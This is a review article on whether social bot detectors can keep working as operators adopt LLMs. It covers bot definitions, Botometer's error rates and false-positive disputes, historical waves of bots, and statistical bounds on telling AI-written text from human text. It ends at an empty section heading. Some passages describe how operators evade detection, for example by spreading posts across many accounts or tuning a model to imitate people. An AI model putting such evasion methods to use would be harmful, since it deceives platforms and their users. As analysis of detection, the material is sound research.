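# Whether bot detection can keep working as bot operators grow more capable

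## Social bots, bot detectors and the claim that detection will fail

A social bot is a social media account run wholly or partly by software. Many bots are openly automated and post headlines, job adverts or emergency warnings. Others pose as people. Their operators, the people or organisations that control them, may use them to inflate a celebrity's following, talk up a share price or make a political opinion look more popular than it is. Computer scientists have been building bot detectors, programs that find these accounts, since 2010, and platforms have removed large numbers of accounts with the help of these programs.

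Detectors have always relied on signs of automation such as repetitive text or a half-empty profile. Large language models (LLMs), AI systems that are trained on text and can write posts and hold conversations, now let an operator fill an account with fluent, varied posts at almost no cost. Several researchers have concluded that detection will eventually fail, though they do not all mean the same thing by failure. Others expect detection to keep working by using different signals.

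### What counts as a bot

Researchers have never agreed on a definition of a social bot. *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research* (Cresci, Yang and colleagues, 2023) defines a bot as any account that software controls totally or partly. It uses this test because automation, unlike malice or skill at imitation, doesn't depend on who is judging. By this definition, a newspaper account that posts every new headline automatically is a bot. In debates about manipulation, the word usually means only an automated account that passes itself off as a person. Most research has focused on these accounts because, as *A Decade of Social Bot Detection* (Cresci, 2020) explains, openly automated ones are easy to find.

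Many accounts are run partly by people and partly by software. A campaigner may write her own replies but use an app to repost. An operator may let software run a hundred accounts and step in only when somebody asks one of them an awkward question. Researchers call both kinds of account cyborgs. Anyone who wanted a convincing fake account once almost had to use one. Grimme, Preuss and colleagues (2017), in *Social Bots: Human-Like by Means of Human Control?*, built Twitter bots and set 30 of them to gain followers and spread harmless content. They concluded that automating an account's behaviour was the easiest option at the time, and that there was still a gap between automating behaviour and automating communication. LLMs have since closed much of that gap.

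What counts as a mistake also depends on the definition. If a detector flags a cyborg as a bot, an evaluator who labelled the account "human" records a false alarm, while one who labelled it "bot" records a success. Cresci and Yang's group therefore recommend grading accounts by their degree of automation instead of classifying them as either human or bot. Much of the disagreement over how well detectors work comes from these differences in definition.

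### From signals to a decision

Most detectors compute a score from signals about an account, then use a threshold to turn the score into a decision.

*Account-history features for social bot detection* (Katyal, 2026) sorts the signals used to detect bots into account data (such as age and number of followers), the text of posts and profiles, and the network of accounts around the account. Botometer, the best-known detector, combines all three. *BotOrNot* (Davis, Varol and colleagues, 2016) presented it, under its original name, as a public service that used more than a thousand signals to measure how closely a Twitter account resembled known bots.

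To build a bot detector that learns from examples, researchers first need ground truth, meaning accounts they can be reasonably sure are bots or humans. A learning algorithm then finds which combinations of signals separate the accounts labelled "bot" from those labelled "human". Botometer uses a random forest, a large collection of decision trees that each cast a vote. By 2019 its training data held 57,155 accounts labelled "bot" and 30,853 labelled "human", according to Gallwitz and Kreil (2022) in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*. They doubt many of the labels, some of which came from laypeople going by their impressions.

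A high score therefore means that an account resembles the bots in the collection. It doesn't directly measure automation, and it becomes less reliable as the accounts under study differ more from those in the collection. For accurate work, *Social Bots: Detection and Challenges* (2023) recommends that researchers label new accounts from the setting they want to study and train a detector on them, but notes that this is often not feasible.

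The share of accounts labelled as bots depends heavily on the threshold, which people choose. In May 2019 Gallwitz and Kreil ran Botometer on 521,991 Twitter accounts that followed German political parties. With a threshold of 3.8 on Botometer's scale of 0 to 5, 51.8% of the accounts were labelled as bots. With the more usual threshold of 2.5, the share was 67%, a difference of roughly 80,000 accounts.

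Some detectors score groups of accounts instead of single ones, looking for behaviour too similar to be a coincidence. The same three steps and the same arithmetic of errors apply to these detectors.

### What the error rates mean

Researchers often measure a detector by its AUC (area under the curve), the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen bot a higher score than a randomly chosen person. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is a perfect ranking. In Katyal's tests, a detector that used only account data reached 0.977 and one that used only text reached 0.830.

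AUC is useful for comparing detectors because it does not depend on the threshold or on how many bots there are. For the same reason, a platform cannot use AUC to work out how many of its users it will wrongly accuse. For that, it needs the share of bots the detector catches, the share of real people the detector wrongly flags (the false positive rate), and the share of all accounts that are bots (the base rate).

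Suppose a platform has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 50,000 (5%) are bots and 950,000 are people. A detector that catches 90% of the bots and wrongly flags 2% of the people will flag 45,000 bots and 19,000 people, so 30% of the flagged accounts belong to people. If the bots improve until the detector catches only half of them, and its false positive rate stays the same, it will flag 25,000 bots and the same 19,000 people. People's share of the flagged accounts then rises to 43%.

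The share of people among the flagged accounts is f(1 − b) / [f(1 − b) + cb], where b is the base rate of bots, c is the share of bots caught and f is the false positive rate. This share rises as bots become rarer. The last row below shows the result for the better detector if only 1% of accounts are bots.

| Bots per 1,000,000 accounts | Share of bots caught | Bots flagged | People flagged (2%) | People among the flagged |
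|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 90% | 45,000 | 19,000 | 30% |
| 50,000 | 50% | 25,000 | 19,000 | 43% |
| 10,000 | 90% | 9,000 | 19,800 | 69% |

Published results can look much better than this because test collections contain far more bots than platforms probably do. Katyal tested on 2,432 Twitter accounts, 43% of them bots. The detector that used account data caught 89% of the bots, and 93% of the accounts it flagged were bots. Those figures imply a false positive rate of about 5%. On the platform in the example, the same error rates would flag about 44,600 bots and 48,000 people, so more than half of the flagged accounts would be human.

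Nobody knows the true base rate. Cresci's 2020 review cites estimates of about 15% of active Twitter accounts in 2017 and 11% of Facebook accounts in 2019, but such estimates have a circular element, which Gallwitz and Kreil set out with Bayes' rule. A detector that makes as few errors as possible should call an account a bot only if

p(bot) × p(signals | bot) > p(human) × p(signals | human).

p(bot) is the base rate. Choosing a threshold amounts to assuming a value for it, so a researcher who estimates the number of bots by counting flagged accounts has already assumed part of the answer. This problem disappears only if the scores of bots and people hardly overlap. One of Botometer's scores assumes a base rate of 15%. Gallwitz and Kreil note that this figure came from an earlier version of Botometer and was not checked manually. Cresci and colleagues reject much of the rest of Gallwitz and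 Kreil's critique but agree that the number of bots is unknown, because some bot networks have never been discovered.

### Four forms of the claim

The prediction that bot detection will fail comes in four forms:

1. The text of posts will stop separating bots from people.
2. No analysis of a single account, whatever signals it uses, will separate them.
3. Groups of coordinated accounts will escape detection too.
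4. Detection will remain possible but will cost too much in wrongly flagged people.

A person can consistently accept some of these claims and reject others. Someone who thinks text no longer reveals bots may still trust account histories, and someone who doubts that bots can be detected one account at a time may still trust signs of coordination. The claim about cost can come true even if every signal remains somewhat useful. In the example above, a detector that still caught half of all bots was wrong about 43% of the accounts it flagged.

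The usual source for the claim about text is Ferrara (2023), in *Social bot detection in the age of ChatGPT*. Katyal, who calls it the standard citation, explains the reasoning most plainly. Older bots wrote awkward, repetitive posts because their operators had only templates and weak paraphrasing software. The faults came from the tools rather than from automation itself, so better tools remove them. Ferrara makes a milder claim than the one the article is now used to support, writing that methods that depend on content "may struggle" and suggesting new ways to examine text, such as looking for traces that a particular model leaves. A year earlier, Grimme, Pohl and colleagues (2022) had given a small demonstration of the concern in *New Automation for Social Bots*. They had the language model GPT-3 write their abstract from the paper's introduction, printed it unedited and disclosed this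 in a footnote. One abstract is little evidence about millions of accounts, but GPT-3 was far weaker than the models operators can use today.

In the summary of a 2020 article, Cresci wrote that recent advances in AI "make individual bots indistinguishable from legitimate users". Cresci was more careful in the body of the article, describing the most sophisticated bots as "hardly distinguishable" when examined one at a time. Cresci based this on evidence that newer bots were evading both the software and the human judges that had caught older ones. Operators were also mixing automatic and manual control, and had begun to use AI for text and profile pictures. Early detectors had assumed that every bot has some feature of its own that sets it apart, and Cresci argued that this was no longer true. The 2020 claim combined a finding about existing bots with a forecast about AI.

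A year before, Boneh, Grotto and colleagues (2019), in *How Relevant is the Turing Test in the Age of Sophisbots?*, had made the broadest forecast of all. A "sophisbot" is their name for a fake human: a program with a face, a personality and opinions, able to keep up an almost unlimited number of conversations at once. They thought such bots were still some distance off. They went through three technical defences, and found each of them wanting:

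- Software can search for flaws in synthetic images and video.
- Cameras can sign what they record, so that viewers can check where a clip came from.
- Public figures can keep a tamper-proof record of their own lives, to disprove any forgery.

It was likely, they concluded, that "there is no robust technological defense", and they turned to law, platform rules and political norms instead.

This paper's most detailed argument concerns deepfakes, which are synthetic videos of real people, although people cite it as a verdict on bot detection. Developers can train the program that makes the video against each new detector, so Boneh and colleagues call detection "a losing battle or at best a stalemate" in the long run. They state two conditions for this argument. The forger must be able to learn enough about the detector quickly, and retraining the forging program must take fewer resources than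 improving the detector. These conditions may not hold for social media accounts, on which the paper reports no experiments. A platform can keep its detector secret, and it can observe things about an account, such as years of activity, that no single video contains.

Neither Cresci nor Ferrara extends the pessimism to groups. Cresci argues that accounts under one operator leave more traces together than a single well-made bot does, because they share a goal and a controller. But he concedes in the same article that detecting coordination at scale is largely an open problem, and that nobody had yet proposed a computational way to tell inauthentic coordination from authentic coordination, such as that of fans and activists. The claim that groups will escape detection builds on these gaps, but it rests mostly on AI swarms, which are sets of AI-controlled accounts with lasting identities that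 pursue a shared goal while varying what they say. If the members of a group stop resembling one another, a detector that looks for resemblance has less to find.

The critique by Gallwitz and Kreil is the closest thing to a founding text for the claim about cost, although it made no predictions about AI. They argued that the accounts Botometer flagged were already almost all people, and they doubted that there were many social bots in the narrow sense. In April 2018, 47% of the members of the US Congress who were on Twitter scored above the usual threshold. A year later the figure was 0.4%, and Gallwitz and Kreil suspect that the developers had added these politicians to the training data as examples of humans. They also drew 109 accounts at regular intervals from the party followers who had scored above 3.8, read their posts, and found no social bots.

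Cresci and colleagues dispute nearly all of this. They say politicians' accounts are a poor test because staff usually run them through dedicated software. They add that Gallwitz and Kreil inspected only 0.04% of the party followers who had scored above the threshold, ignored suspended accounts, and labelled accounts that cross-posted through apps as human. The small percentage is a weak objection, because the number of accounts inspected matters, not their share of the total. If even one in twenty flagged accounts had been a bot, a sample of 109 would have had less than a 1% chance of missing them all. Leaving out suspended accounts is a more serious problem, because one would expect to find bots among them. The labelling is too, because Cresci and colleagues define cross-posting through an app as automation, while Gallwitz and Kreil treat it as ordinary human behaviour. These objections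 leave the false positive rate uncertain, but they do not justify reporting every flagged account as a bot.

Bot detectors can also harm users they mistake for bots. Ferrara lists suspension and the removal of posts among the consequences, and treats both as possible infringements of free speech. The acceptable number of errors depends on how a platform responds to a flag. A platform that asks for further proof can tolerate more errors than one that deletes the account.

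### The expectation that detection will adapt

Most of the researchers whom pessimists quote expect detection to continue in a different form. Ferrara wants detectors to combine text with images, network structure and behaviour. Cresci wants them to measure suspicious coordination instead of classifying each account. Cresci and colleagues (2023) list both "bot detection is solved" and "bot detection is useless" as misconceptions. They acknowledge that no technical advance so far has eased the problem for long. But platforms have removed malicious accounts based on academic findings, and Cresci and colleagues think being able to catch some bots is better than catching none.

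Katyal makes the most direct case for changing the signals that detectors use. An operator can rewrite every post but cannot edit the platform's record of when an account was created or what it has done since, so a detector that relies on this record uses signals that are hard to fake. Katyal concedes that this defence does not cover accounts that an operator has left to age while building up ordinary-looking activity, or accounts stolen from real people, whose history is genuine.

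## How earlier detectors lost their accuracy

Researchers who expect bot detection to fail usually begin with its history, which is mostly about Twitter because the company gave researchers free access to its data until 2023. Detectors that had worked well on one generation of Twitter bots did badly on the next, and so did people who tried to spot the newer ones by eye.

### Three waves of bots

*A Decade of Social Bot Detection* divides Twitter's bots into three waves. Bots in the first wave, up to about 2011, had few connections, posted little and showed obvious signs of automation. Between 2011 and 2013, the computer scientist Chao Yang and colleagues described a second wave, with more connections and more varied posts. Yang and colleagues built a classifier for these bots based on an account's relationships, the timing of its posts and its level of automation, and it worked well at first.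 From 2016, researchers reported a third wave of bots with much more convincing profiles, which the classifier could not recognise.

The waves are better understood as types of bot than as periods. In the main experiment on the third wave, the average creation dates of the "new" bots fell between 2011 and 2014. One group of crude scam bots in the same experiment also dated from 2014, so operators evidently kept making simple bots after better ones existed.

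### The 2017 experiment

Cresci, Di Pietro and colleagues (2017) reported that experiment in *The Paradigm-Shift of Social Spambots*. They had found almost a thousand accounts that retweeted every post by a candidate for mayor of Rome within minutes. The accounts had stolen photos, invented biographies and thousands of followers, most of them real people. Between retweets they posted songs and quotations. The researchers added two more groups of third-wave bots, one promoting a phone app and the other advertising products on Amazon. They compared these bots with 3,474 people who had answered a question on Twitter, and with several older types of bot, including fake followers the researchers had bought.

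They first checked which accounts Twitter had suspended after several years of activity. Cresci's 2020 review sums up the result as a removal rate of 60% for older bots and 5% for newer ones. The separate groups give a less tidy picture:

| Group | Type | Accounts | Suspended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scam-link spammers | Older | 100 | 99% |
| Bought fake followers | Older | 3,351 | 73% |
| Training bots for Chao Yang's classifier | Older | 1,000 | 9% |
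| Retweeters of the Rome candidate | Newer | 994 | 5% |
| App promoters | Newer | 3,457 | 4% |
| Amazon advertisers | Newer | 467 | 0% |

Bought followers made up 93% of the older bots that Twitter removed. Twitter had suspended very few of the second-wave bots, although those accounts dated from 2009 on average. It was good at removing the crudest bots and poor at removing the rest, but that doesn't mean it had become worse at removing bots. Suspensions are also only a rough measure of what a platform can detect, because they depend on what it chooses to punish.

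Next, the researchers paid 247 Twitter users to judge 4,428 accounts, with at least three people voting on each. The raters recognised 91% of the older bots but only 24% of the newer ones, and correctly identified 92% of the real people as human. The study's design widened the gap between older and newer bots. Raters first had to pass a test in which all the bots were of an older type, which excluded anyone who couldn't recognise that type. The older bots in the main task were also easy to spot because they posted job adverts over and over.

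The raters saw one account at a time and earned two cents for each. Cresci and colleagues had labelled the accounts by comparing many of them side by side and looking for shared behaviour. People could therefore still recognise these bots by comparing accounts, but no longer from a quick look at a single profile.

Finally, the team tested detectors on two collections of accounts, each half people and half third-wave bots. Chao Yang's classifier caught 17% of the Rome bots and 41% of the Amazon bots. Botometer caught 21% of the Rome bots but 95% of the Amazon bots, which were supposedly undetectable.

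Two methods that compare accounts with one another caught 86% to 97% of the bots in both collections. Both had an advantage because they look for the same kind of similarity that the researchers used to label the bots. The researchers had developed one of these methods themselves, and the other worked only after they replaced part of it. Another method, which grouped accounts mainly by the content of their posts, caught about a third of the bots.

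### Why unfamiliar bots escape

Bots run by the same operator often share quirks, such as when they post or which templates they use. A detector trained on these bots learns the quirks, which identify that operator's bots almost perfectly but may not help identify anyone else's.

Echeverría, De Cristofaro and colleagues (2018), in *LOBO*, tested how well a classifier detects kinds of bots that were missing from its training data. The title stands for "leave one botnet out", and a botnet is a group of bots under common control. The researchers collected more than 1.5 million bots of about twenty kinds, along with over a million accounts that they assumed to be human. A classifier trained on examples of every kind was right about 97% of the time. They then removed one kind from the training data, retrained the classifier and tested it on the missing kind, and repeated this for each kind. On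 average, the classifier caught 55% of the unfamiliar bots. When they used 500 bots of each kind, so that the largest botnets could not dominate, the average was 58%.

Echeverría and colleagues are too harsh in calling the first result almost as bad as random. A coin toss would wrongly flag half of all people, whereas their classifier, when trained on every kind of bot, wrongly flagged about 1%. The differences between botnets are more informative than the average. In the second test, the classifier caught 98% of one unfamiliar botnet but less than 1% of another, which was one of the third-wave groups from the 2017 experiment.

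Even simple bots can be unfamiliar to a detector. One botnet in the collection consisted of half a million accounts with no followers, which posted a few links just after they were created and then stopped posting. Botometer gave fewer than 3% of a sample of these accounts a score above 0.5, the usual threshold for classifying an account as a bot.

The standard tests of detectors can hide this weakness. In *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets*, Hays, Schutzman and colleagues (2023) looked for the simplest rules that would separate bots from people in the collections researchers use to compare detectors. In the collection from the 2017 experiment, checking only whether an account had used the word "earthquake" classified 98% of accounts correctly. The people in that collection came from an earlier project on natural disasters, which had contacted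 users who tweeted the word. In another collection, checking only whether Twitter had verified the account was 82% accurate, five points below the best published detector, because the collection's creators had automatically labelled verified accounts as human.

Hays and colleagues then trained classifiers on nine of ten collections at a time and tested them on the tenth. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of bots caught and the share of people correctly cleared. Guessing scores 0.5. The classifiers scored between 0.52 and 0.57 on six of the ten collections. The better results came mostly from collections that shared accounts or collection methods with the training data.

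In their 2023 article on misconceptions about bot research, Cresci and colleagues object that using rules of this kind is cheating, because verified status had helped to decide the labels. This objection mostly supports the finding, since a complicated detector can learn the same shortcuts without anyone noticing. They add that Hays and colleagues tested only detectors that learn from labelled examples, and none that look for similarities within groups, which does limit the finding.

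Hays and colleagues call for more careful sampling and labelling as the remedy, but Cresci and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a complete and unbiased collection, because operators try to stay hidden and nobody can randomly sample undiscovered botnets.

### Botometer from 2014 to 2023

Botometer's developers expected to have to retrain it. *Arming the public with artificial intelligence to counter social bots* (Kai-Cheng Yang, Varol and colleagues, 2019) describes its first three versions. The first, released in May 2014, was trained on accounts that researchers had attracted in 2009 and 2010 with honeypots, dummy accounts set up as bait. The second added accounts labelled by hand in 2016. The third, from May 2018, added purchased followers, a large set of pornographic bots and the bots from the 2017 experiment. It also used new signals, such as a mismatch between an account's time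 zone and that of its followers.

Retraining seems to have worked on the bots it covered. When Echeverría and colleagues ran Botometer on the surviving third-wave bots for their 2018 paper, it flagged between 92% and 99% of each group. They do not say which version they used, but the third version's training data included those bots. Kai-Cheng Yang's team also found that adding new kinds of bot to the training data did not make Botometer worse at recognising the old ones. Its AUC on data like its training data rose from 0.95 to 0.97, although accuracy was generally lower on kinds of bot left out of training. A fourth version was available by October 2020. *Public Opinion Manipulation on Social Media*, a study of Twitter during the COVID-19 pandemic, reports that version's AUC as 0.99 under experimental conditions.

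This cycle of updates needed a steady supply of data. Botometer calculated its scores from data it fetched through Twitter's API, the interface that outside programs use to exchange data with the platform. In 2023 Twitter ended free API access for researchers, which cut off Botometer's free supply. Researchers also lost their main source of new bots for training detectors, just as operators were starting to use LLMs. Cresci and colleagues point out that operators lost much less, because they can run accounts without the API.

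Twitter still holds this data and can train detectors on it, so this part of the decline affects outsiders. The EU's Digital Services Act now requires large platforms to give researchers data on reasonable request. Cresci and colleagues consider the access offered so far much more limited than the old access, and the rules about who may join the programmes opaque.

### The missing ground truth

All of these results depend on knowing which accounts were bots, and often people had to judge that for themselves. In *Social Fingerprinting* (2017), by the same team as the 2017 experiment, two postgraduate students labelled two groups of third-wave bots. Hays and colleagues found that people had labelled most of the benchmark collections by hand. They also cite evidence that annotators are too quick to label an account as a bot when they disagree with its opinions.

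This reliance on human judgement is a problem, given the finding that people recognised only 24% of the newer bots. If annotators who look at accounts one by one do no better, they will label many convincing bots as people. A detector trained on those labels learns to let similar bots through, and a better detector that flags them gets a lower score when tested against the same labels.

Bots that nobody has detected are missing from the datasets used to test detectors, which makes detectors look better than they are. Suspended bots can also be missing, which has the opposite effect. Echeverría and colleagues could download only accounts that Twitter had not yet suspended, and only one account was left from one group of scam bots. Their tests therefore omit many of the bots that were easiest to catch. Nobody knows which effect is larger, so a fall in measured accuracy may come from better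 bots, poorer labels or a change in the kinds of bot that researchers found.

### The dispute over false positives

Like Gallwitz and Kreil, Rauchfleisch and Kaiser think that many reported bots were people. In *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research* (2020), they ran the third version of Botometer daily for three months on 4,134 accounts, which belonged to German and American legislators, openly labelled bots, and users whom Botometer's developers had classified. The AUC was 0.85, compared with 0.94 in an earlier paper by the developers.

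Rauchfleisch and Kaiser then calculated how Botometer would perform if 15% of accounts were bots, the top of the 9% to 15% range that Varol, Ferrara and colleagues (2017) had estimated for active Twitter accounts in *Online Human-Bot Interactions*. With a strict threshold of 0.76 on a scale from 0 to 1, 41% of the flagged accounts would belong to people, and Botometer would miss about 80% of the bots. These figures imply that it would wrongly flag only about 2.5% of human accounts. Scores also changed from day to day, and over the three months 27% of the openly labelled bots in the main group had scores on both sides of the threshold.

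Botometer's developers replied that some of the German politicians' accounts might be partly automated. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser rechecked the 27 politicians whom Botometer had wrongly flagged and found automation in one case, a politician whose Facebook posts also appeared on Twitter. Most of the others had hardly been posting.

The missed bots are weaker evidence against Botometer, because it was trained mainly on spammers and fake followers. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser chose openly labelled bots, expecting them to be the easiest cases, but a bot built for amusement may look nothing like a spammer or a fake follower, even if it is openly labelled.

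In a published study, Adam Dunn and colleagues used Botometer to measure how far bots spread criticism of vaccines, and counted 197,971 of 5.1 million accounts as bots. Dunn's team shared its list of bots, and Gallwitz and Kreil checked every 1,500th account, 132 in all. Eleven no longer existed, five were harmless automated accounts, such as a feed of Dutch research jobs, and 116 showed no sign of automation. Many belonged to people whom Gallwitz and Kreil could identify by name, including a paediatrician and a specialist in trauma surgery.

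Cresci and colleagues repeat two of their objections to the sample of party followers, about missing accounts and the definition of a bot. Neither changes this result much. Even if all 11 missing accounts had been bots, 88% of the sample would still have been human, and accounts with no automation are not bots under either definition. The 2017 experiment suggests a better objection: people who inspect accounts one at a time overlook convincing bots. Identifying the owners answers this objection for only some of the accounts.

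Other studies have had similar results. Gallwitz and Kreil describe one on the face mask debate, in which researchers inspected 500 accounts by hand and found no bots, although Botometer had flagged 29. In another study, on attitudes to vaccines, 67 of the 68 accounts that Botometer flagged turned out to be human.

The way researchers used the scores is partly to blame. Yang and colleagues had explained that Botometer's main score does not account for how rare bots are, and had offered an alternative score that assumes 15% of accounts are bots. But when Rauchfleisch and Kaiser used that alternative with a threshold from a published study, 45% of the flagged accounts were still human.

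The false positives also cast some doubt on the claim that bots are becoming more human-like. If researchers count people as bots, their "bots" will look like people. This can't explain the Rome accounts, which all retweeted one politician within minutes, but it could explain part of the human-like behaviour in collections labelled using a detector's scores or an annotator's impression.

### What retraining can repair

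The recorded failures involve particular detectors and particular bots, and many happened because the detector hadn't been trained on that kind of bot. New examples can fix a detector that is out of date in this way, sometimes quickly. When Echeverría and colleagues added 32 bots from the third-wave group to their classifier's training data, the share of that group it caught rose from 0.8% to 95%. But someone has to find those first examples, and until then the bots go largely undetected.

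New examples would not help if bots and people looked the same in everything that a detector measures. There are only hints of this in past results. Adding 256 examples of bots that researchers had caught with honeypots raised the share of such bots that the classifier detected from 80% to just 84%, and on a plot of all the accounts, these bots lay mostly among the ordinary users. The bots may have resembled people, or the honeypots may have caught some people by mistake, and we can't tell which without better ground truth.

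## The statistical limit on telling bots from people

Retraining a detector can't help once bots and people produce the same signals. Statisticians measure how much two sources of signals differ with the total variation distance (TV), which runs from 0 for identical sources to 1 for sources that never produce the same signal.

If 30% of bot posts contain a link and 10% of human posts do, testing for links gives a gap of 0.2 between bots and people. The total variation distance (TV) is the largest gap that any yes-or-no test of a post can produce, however complicated the test. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) explains that if bots and people are equally common, any detector is wrong at least (1 − TV)/2 of the time. At a TV of 0.2, that is 40%, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

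### The total variation bound

The best-known argument that detection will fail comes from Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* They proved a limit on the AUC of every possible detector. Flagging is itself a yes-or-no test, so at any threshold,

share of bots caught ≤ false positive rate + TV.

If we plot the share of bots caught against the false positive rate for every threshold, the AUC is the area under the curve. The inequality keeps the curve below a line that starts at a height of TV and rises at 45 degrees until it reaches 1. Above that line lies a right triangle with two sides of length 1 − TV. Its area is (1 − TV)²/2, and subtracting this from 1 gives

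AUC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

If TV is 0.2, no detector can have an AUC above 0.68. If TV is 0.05, the limit is 0.55, which is barely better than guessing. More training data or computing power would not change either limit.

For a platform, the inequality that limits the share of bots caught matters more than the AUC. With a TV of 0.2 and a false positive rate of 2%, a detector catches at most 22% of bots. On the example platform of 50,000 bots and 950,000 people, the detector would flag at most 11,000 bots along with 19,000 people, so at least 63% of the flagged accounts would be human.

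The theorem doesn't show that TV is small or shrinking. Sadasivan and colleagues assume that it shrinks as LLMs improve, and they support this with two experiments. In one, they trained small neural networks on artificial text, for which they could calculate TV exactly, and larger networks produced text closer to the original. In the other, they compared web text with the output of four sizes of GPT-2, an early LLM. Real text has too many possible word sequences to calculate TV directly, so they sorted the vocabulary into five groups and compared sequences of groups. The output of larger models was again closer. But grouping words can only hide differences, so the true distances may have been much larger.

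*Uncertainty in Authorship* (2025) turns the assumption into a forecast, calling detection "a transient phenomenon" that will end once models write enough like people. Recent results do not fit this forecast, at least for long texts, because LLMs have become much better writers without becoming statistically similar to human ones. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) tested detection on documents that averaged 751 words. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of the texts written entirely by AI and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human texts. TV is at least as large as the gap between those two rates, so it must be about 0.97 or more for these documents.

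A social media post contains far less evidence than a 751-word document, though. Sadasivan and colleagues also point out that someone could deliberately lower TV by training a model to imitate a particular group of people.

### Pooling many posts

An account usually has more than one post. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) replied to Sadasivan and colleagues in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, using Twitter bots as their example. They argued that any fixed difference between bots and people becomes detectable with enough posts.

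Their proof starts from the yes-or-no test with the largest gap, which equals TV. Suppose a share p of human posts pass this test, so that a share p + TV of bot posts do. The detector counts how many of an account's n posts pass, and calls the account a bot if the share is above p + TV/2. If the posts are independent of one another, the chance that a person lands on the wrong side is at most e^(−n·TV²/2), and the same limit holds for a bot. Both chances shrink towards zero as n grows. From this, Chakraborty and colleagues derive the number of posts that is enough for an AUC of A:

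n ≥ (1/TV²) × ln(2/(1 − A)).

For an AUC of 0.9, this gives 75 posts if TV is 0.2 and about 1,200 if TV is 0.05. The theorem states that this many posts are necessary, but the proof shows only that they are sufficient. The proof also assumes that the best detector always reaches the upper limit on AUC, which is not true in general. Correcting that step raises the number of posts by less than a factor of two.

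Often far fewer posts are enough, because the number needed does not depend on TV alone. *Communication-constrained hypothesis testing* (2022) sets out the standard result, which uses the Hellinger distance, a measure that gives more weight to rare but revealing differences. Suppose one in 20 of a bot's posts contains a mistake no person would make. Its TV from people is 0.05, and 32 posts are enough for an AUC of 0.9. Now suppose a bot includes a link in 52.5% of its posts and people include one in 47.5% of theirs. Its TV is also 0.05, but a detector would need about 330 posts. The number needed can grow in proportion to 1/TV, as with the rare mistake, or to 1/TV², as with the links.

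Most detectors produce a score instead of a yes or no. Suppose the scores of individual posts follow a normal distribution, and bots' posts score 0.2 standard deviations higher on average than people's. Averaging the scores of n independent posts leaves the difference in means unchanged but divides the standard deviation by √n. The AUC is then Φ(0.2√n/√2), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x.

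| Posts per account | AUC | Bots caught at a 2% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 | 3% |
| 5 | 0.62 | 5% |
| 20 | 0.74 | 12% |
| 100 | 0.92 | 48% |
| 400 | 0.998 | 97% |

A difference between bots and people that is almost useless for classifying an account from one post becomes decisive after 400. With 100 posts per account, the detector has an AUC of 0.92 but still misses half the bots. Real differences can be larger than in this example. *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content* (2026) reports that one detector reached an AUC of about 0.97 with 20 messages per user.

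An operator can also spread the same 100 posts over 20 accounts. Each account then has five posts, and the AUC per account falls to 0.62. The 100 posts still contain as much evidence as before, so a detector that scored all 20 accounts together would reach an AUC of 0.92 again, but it would first have to work out which accounts belong together.

Even without grouping accounts, a platform can use pooled posts to estimate how much of its content comes from bots. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) similarly estimates the share of LLM text in academic papers and peer reviews, using a method developed by Weixin Liang and colleagues. The method treats a collection as a mixture of human and LLM text and finds the proportion that best fits the words in it. Such an estimate would help with the unknown base rate, but it wouldn't show which accounts are bots.

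A platform that rechecks an account after every post gives each user many chances to trigger a false alarm. *Online Detection of LLM-Generated Texts via Sequential Hypothesis Testing by Betting* (2024) addresses this with a detector that places imaginary bets that the next text will not look human, and flags the source only if its winnings grow large enough. Human text rarely produces winnings that large, so the overall false alarm rate stays below a chosen level however long the checking continues. The method still needs a score whose average differs between LLMs and people.

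### When more posts stop helping

Sadasivan and colleagues answered that independent samples are hard to get. Sentences in a document are correlated, and a Twitter bot may not post long texts without human involvement.

Correlation does not always hinder detection much. Each word in a text depends on the words before it, yet *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (2025) proves that false positive and false negative rates can both fall exponentially with text length when the detector is looking for the output of one known model. The correlation that does hinder detection comes from habits that run through everything an account posts.

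Suppose that, in the worked example, a tenth of the variation in scores comes from lasting differences between accounts and the rest from differences between posts. The AUC for 100 posts then falls from 0.92 to 0.67, and even an unlimited number of posts would leave it at 0.67. More posts allow a detector to measure an account's habits more precisely, but that doesn't help when a person's habits happen to resemble a bot's.

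Chakraborty and colleagues extended their theorem to dependent posts. They divided an account's posts into topics, assumed that posts depend on each other only within a topic, and concluded that detection remains possible for any TV above zero. But their formula contains a term that grows with the number of posts per topic. If all the posts belong to one topic, the proof works only when the strength of the dependence, on a scale from 0 to 1, is less than about half of TV. The theorem therefore doesn't cover small differences between accounts with strong habits.

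Both 2023 papers also treat human writing as a single distribution, when in fact everybody writes differently. Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, works out what follows for universities, which often judge a single essay without knowing how its author normally writes. If a share s of people write so much like an AI that the TV between them and it is at most d, and a detector catches a share c of AI texts, then

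average false positive rate ≥ s × (c − d).

In Garland's example, 10% of students write within a total variation distance of 0.05 of the AI, and the detector catches 80% of AI essays. It must then wrongly flag at least 7.5% of all students on average, or 750 out of 10,000. If the university caps each student's risk of a false accusation at 1%, the detector can catch at most 6% of AI essays. These limits apply to any detector, even if the AI doesn't improve.

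Garland chose these numbers for illustration and says that nobody has measured them directly. Desai and colleagues' results suggest a much smaller overlap for long documents in English. A detector can catch 97% of AI texts while flagging about 0.01% of human ones only if at most about one human text in 9,000 came from a source within a TV of 0.05 of the AI. Posts are shorter and more formulaic than essays, so the overlap on social media could be much larger.

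Garland suggests that universities build a profile of each student's writing. A platform can similarly compare an account with its own past. This could reveal a stolen account, but it would not help detect an account that software has run from the start.

### Accounts that mix human and automated posts

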